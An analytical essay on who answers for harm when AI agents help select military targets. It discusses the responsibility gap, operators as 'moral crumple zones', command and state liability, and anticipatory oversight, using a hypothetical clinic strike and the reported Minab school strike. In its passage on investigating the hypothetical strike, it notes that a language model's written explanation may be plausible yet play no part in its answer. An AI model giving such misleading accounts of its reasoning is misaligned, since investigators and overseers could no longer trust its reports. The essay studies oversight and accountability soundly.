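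Another reply is that responsibility doesn't have to rest on one person. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command makes the problem solvable, since a hierarchy already spreads responsibility among its members. This fits how armies investigate accidents, where a board may fault the crew, their training and the maintenance schedule together. But spreading responsibility can also dilute it, so that five people who each made a small mistake may receive only mild reprimands after a strike that killed a hundred. Annett and Giordano warn that as autonomy increases, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes less clear who caused an outcome.

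Some philosophers accept that there may be a responsibility gap but think it could be worth having if fewer people die. Suppose one way of fighting wrongly kills 100 civilians, and investigators can name a culpable person for each death. Another way kills 60, and nobody is to blame for 20 of those deaths. It would be strange to tell the 40 people who would have lived that they had to die so that somebody could answer for every death. Sparrow's demand for respect matters, but killing someone wrongs them more than leaving nobody to blame for their death.

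This reply depends on knowing that the second way kills fewer people, and the United States is now less able to find out. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). The same day, the American commander of the Iran war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Without such records, nobody can show that AI has made strikes safer.

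### Why blame lands on the operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that somebody usually is blamed when an automated system causes harm, though philosophers had worried that nobody would be. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control. Elish compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

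Elish drew on accidents such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the signal to close had been sent. They misjudged the state of the reactor and were blamed in early accounts. She also examined Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had rarely flown by hand at that altitude had to take over within seconds.

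These are case histories, so they show how the pattern works but not how common it is. In both cases the operators also made mistakes. Still, there are reasons to expect the same pattern with military agents. An officer's approval is recorded with a name and a time, whereas a decision to halve the targeting staff may have passed through a dozen meetings. Prosecutors and superiors also find it easier to ask why the officer approved a strike than why the screen looked as it did. A rule that a person must approve every strike could protect the institution more than the people on the ground.

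### What the law offers

Military law has a doctrine that can hold superiors responsible for crimes their subordinates commit. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Under Additional Protocol I and the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty if they knew or had reason to know that forces under their control were committing crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has joined neither treaty, but its military law includes a version of the doctrine.

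The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI agents badly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a crime requires a guilty mind. An agent that proposes a clinic as a target has committed no crime that its commander could have prevented or punished. The duty to prevent makes more sense than the duty to punish, since a commander can withdraw an agent after its first serious mistake. If she knew that it kept choosing clinics and went on using it, she could be guilty of unlawful attacks herself, and prosecutors wouldn't need this doctrine.

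Most errors involve carelessness, which war crimes law seldom covers. Militaries can discipline people for it, but the penalties are often light. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon found that the personnel involved had not known they were firing on a hospital. It disciplined 16 of them, none of whom faced a court-martial.

The rules on state responsibility don't require proof that any individual had a guilty mind. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and an agent that those forces deploy is one of their tools. Someone still has to show that the state broke a rule. After the strike on the school in Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reported use of outdated targeting data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. On that reasoning, the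 state's responsibility doesn't depend on whether anyone meant to hit a school or which machine suggested the target.

Victims with a claim may still struggle to get compensation. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was part of a war crime of indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but the mission's report is not binding and Washington rejects the finding. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, American courts dismissed the families' claims against the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system, because federal law bars suits over combat. The families received money only after Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice and Washington agreed in 1996 to pay them $61.8 million without admitting liability.

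Liability without fault would go further, because a state would have to pay for certain harms however careful it had been. A 1972 treaty already applies this rule to satellites, requiring a country that launches one to pay for the damage it does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a related idea for autonomous weapons, "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations even when no individual is guilty.

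Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to cover losses from accidents that are nobody's fault. That seems fair when the people who bear the loss also benefit from the machine. A family in a bombed city gets no benefit, which is a good reason to make the attacking state pay. Having to pay would also give the state a reason to test its agents. But governments that resisted even the words "human control" in Geneva are unlikely to accept automatic liability, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. The family could also be paid without learning who chose their house as a target.

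### Answering for arrangements made in advance

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. They argue that someone can owe an answer without having done anything wrong.

They start from the premise that nobody can check each action of a busy agent without losing the benefit of using one, so most oversight has to happen before the agent acts. The person it works for writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and when it must call a person. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises the agenda. The colonel's grant already covers limits and when the agent must call a person. She would have to add considerations, such as keeping the fuel convoys running, and look for patterns that no single action reveals. For example,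 the agent might have a good reason for each workstation it cuts off and still, over a month, disconnect the medical unit three times as often as any other unit.

The person responsible for an agent's agenda has a duty to inspect and revise it. This duty comes with her role, just as a surgeon's role brings a duty to guard against harm in the operating theatre. When something goes wrong, the question is whether the agenda was adequate for her role and whether she had inspected and revised it with care that matched the risk. Whether she foresaw the particular harm matters much less. She can justify what happened, admit that the agenda was deficient and explain why it would be unfair to blame her, or show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. Otherwise, she owes an acknowledgement or an apology, and may deserve blame. The people whose interests the agenda should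 have protected have a right to ask her for an explanation, even if she can't reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected to this kind of view, arguing that a person cannot owe an answer for a harm she had no opportunity to avoid. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm is enough to make her answerable. The colonel had that opportunity, although she had no chance to respond at the moment the agent cut off the laptop.

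Baum and colleagues accept that sometimes nobody deserves blame, so their account doesn't refute Matthias or Sparrow on that point. It meets part of Sparrow's demand, because the relatives would learn who was responsible and what the reasons were. Some will find "I took every reasonable precaution" an inadequate answer. The account also leaves open who should pay compensation.

For an army, the main weakness of Baum and colleagues' account is that it covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They expressly leave out cases in which several people share oversight or an institution is in charge. At the depot, Congress, the department, a general and the colonel may each have written part of the agenda. Their idea that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it still applies. The supplier can be fully answerable for a gateway that failed to enforce a limit, and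 the colonel fully answerable for relying on it, though somebody would have to decide whom to question first.

They also conclude that people should put off using an agent until they can oversee it in this way, and they think the track record of current agents suggests that the conditions are not met. Few commanders would accept such a delay in wartime. A narrower rule seems reasonable: a commander who can't read an agent's record shouldn't give it tasks she will have to answer for.

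A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department holds the operator and the chain of command, not the software, responsible for using AI lawfully. This agrees with Baum and colleagues' view that software cannot answer for anything. But the official did not say how the operator and the chain of command share responsibility, mention the company that built the tool, or address harm that breaks no law. Elish's cases suggest that if nobody settles how responsibility is divided before a mistake, the operator will carry most of it.

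### A wrong target, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an agent reviews a week of drone video and radio intercepts and ranks forty buildings for a targeting officer. Building 17 was a militia headquarters until a clinic moved in 14 months ago. The agent still proposes it as a target because it is listed in an old database entry as a headquarters and a militia leader's phone appeared there twice that week, when he was visiting his injured brother. A medical charity had sent the clinic's coordinates to a liaison office, but staff there entered them in a separate system that the agent doesn't search. The officer sees a label, a confidence score and a photograph. She approves the strike after 40 seconds, and it kills 11 people.

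Several people could have prevented this, and a different record would show each one's part.

| Who | What they could have done | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's engineers | Warned the department that the model trusts old entries too readily | Test results and the warnings the company sent |
| The officials who tested the agent | Tried it on buildings that had changed use | The test plan and the cases in it |
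| The liaison office | Passed the coordinates to the targeting staff | Time stamps in both databases |
| The general who set the pace | Allowed more time or fewer targets | The order, the shift roster and the review queue |
| The targeting officer | Opened the file and noticed the age of the entry | A copy of her screen, the time she spent and the files she opened |

Small changes in the facts change who is to blame. If the screen clearly showed the entry's date and nobody was rushing the officer, she was careless. If the screen hid the date and she had 30 buildings to approve in 20 minutes, most of the fault lies with the general, especially if testers had told him about the weakness. If the engineers knew about it and kept quiet, they share the fault. If the clinic had moved in the night before, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, but the general would still owe the families an explanation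 of why he used the agent and what checks he had ordered.

Investigators could test some of these judgments by showing the same screen to 20 other officers for 40 seconds each. If 17 of them approved the strike, punishing this officer would be unfair, and the next one would probably make the same mistake. Investigators could also rerun the agent 100 times on the same material. If it proposed the clinic in 90 of those runs, an ordinary test should have found the problem. If it did so in three, testers could easily have missed it. Rerunning the agent works only if the command has kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and everything it read. The agent's written explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. Annett and Giordano call for decision logs that auditors can check. For a targeting agent, those logs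 would need to include what the officer saw as well as what the agent did.

The strike on Minab closely resembles this case. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on February 28, the first day of the war, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The site had once been part of a military compound, but it had long been walled off with its own entrance, and satellite images showed a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express article that draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school on its own.

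Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on the Maven system and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, its maker, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition rules out this arrangement, in which users expected the software to catch stale data and the supplier disclaimed responsibility for doing so. Palantir has since built tools that look for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the check was feasible, though not that anyone had asked for it before.

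Decisions higher up also contributed. The order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets, and American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The administration had also cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. That programme once had about 200 people and planned to map where civilians were before an attack and investigate reports of harm afterwards, according to ProPublica. An article in Lawfare blamed the department's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not its use of AI. The reported facts mostly support this, but staff's misplaced trust in the software was part of that process.

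If the officials' account is right, several people could have prevented the Minab strike with ordinary care, so it doesn't show the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Much of the evidence exists, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But the public cannot tell which of them knew what, because the department that would have to answer for the strike also holds the records. In October its senior officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections at the earliest, although people familiar with it said it had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December there was no sign of its release.

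The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. Under that wording, the department could postpone the deadline by not declaring the report complete. In October it said publicly that the investigation was still under way.
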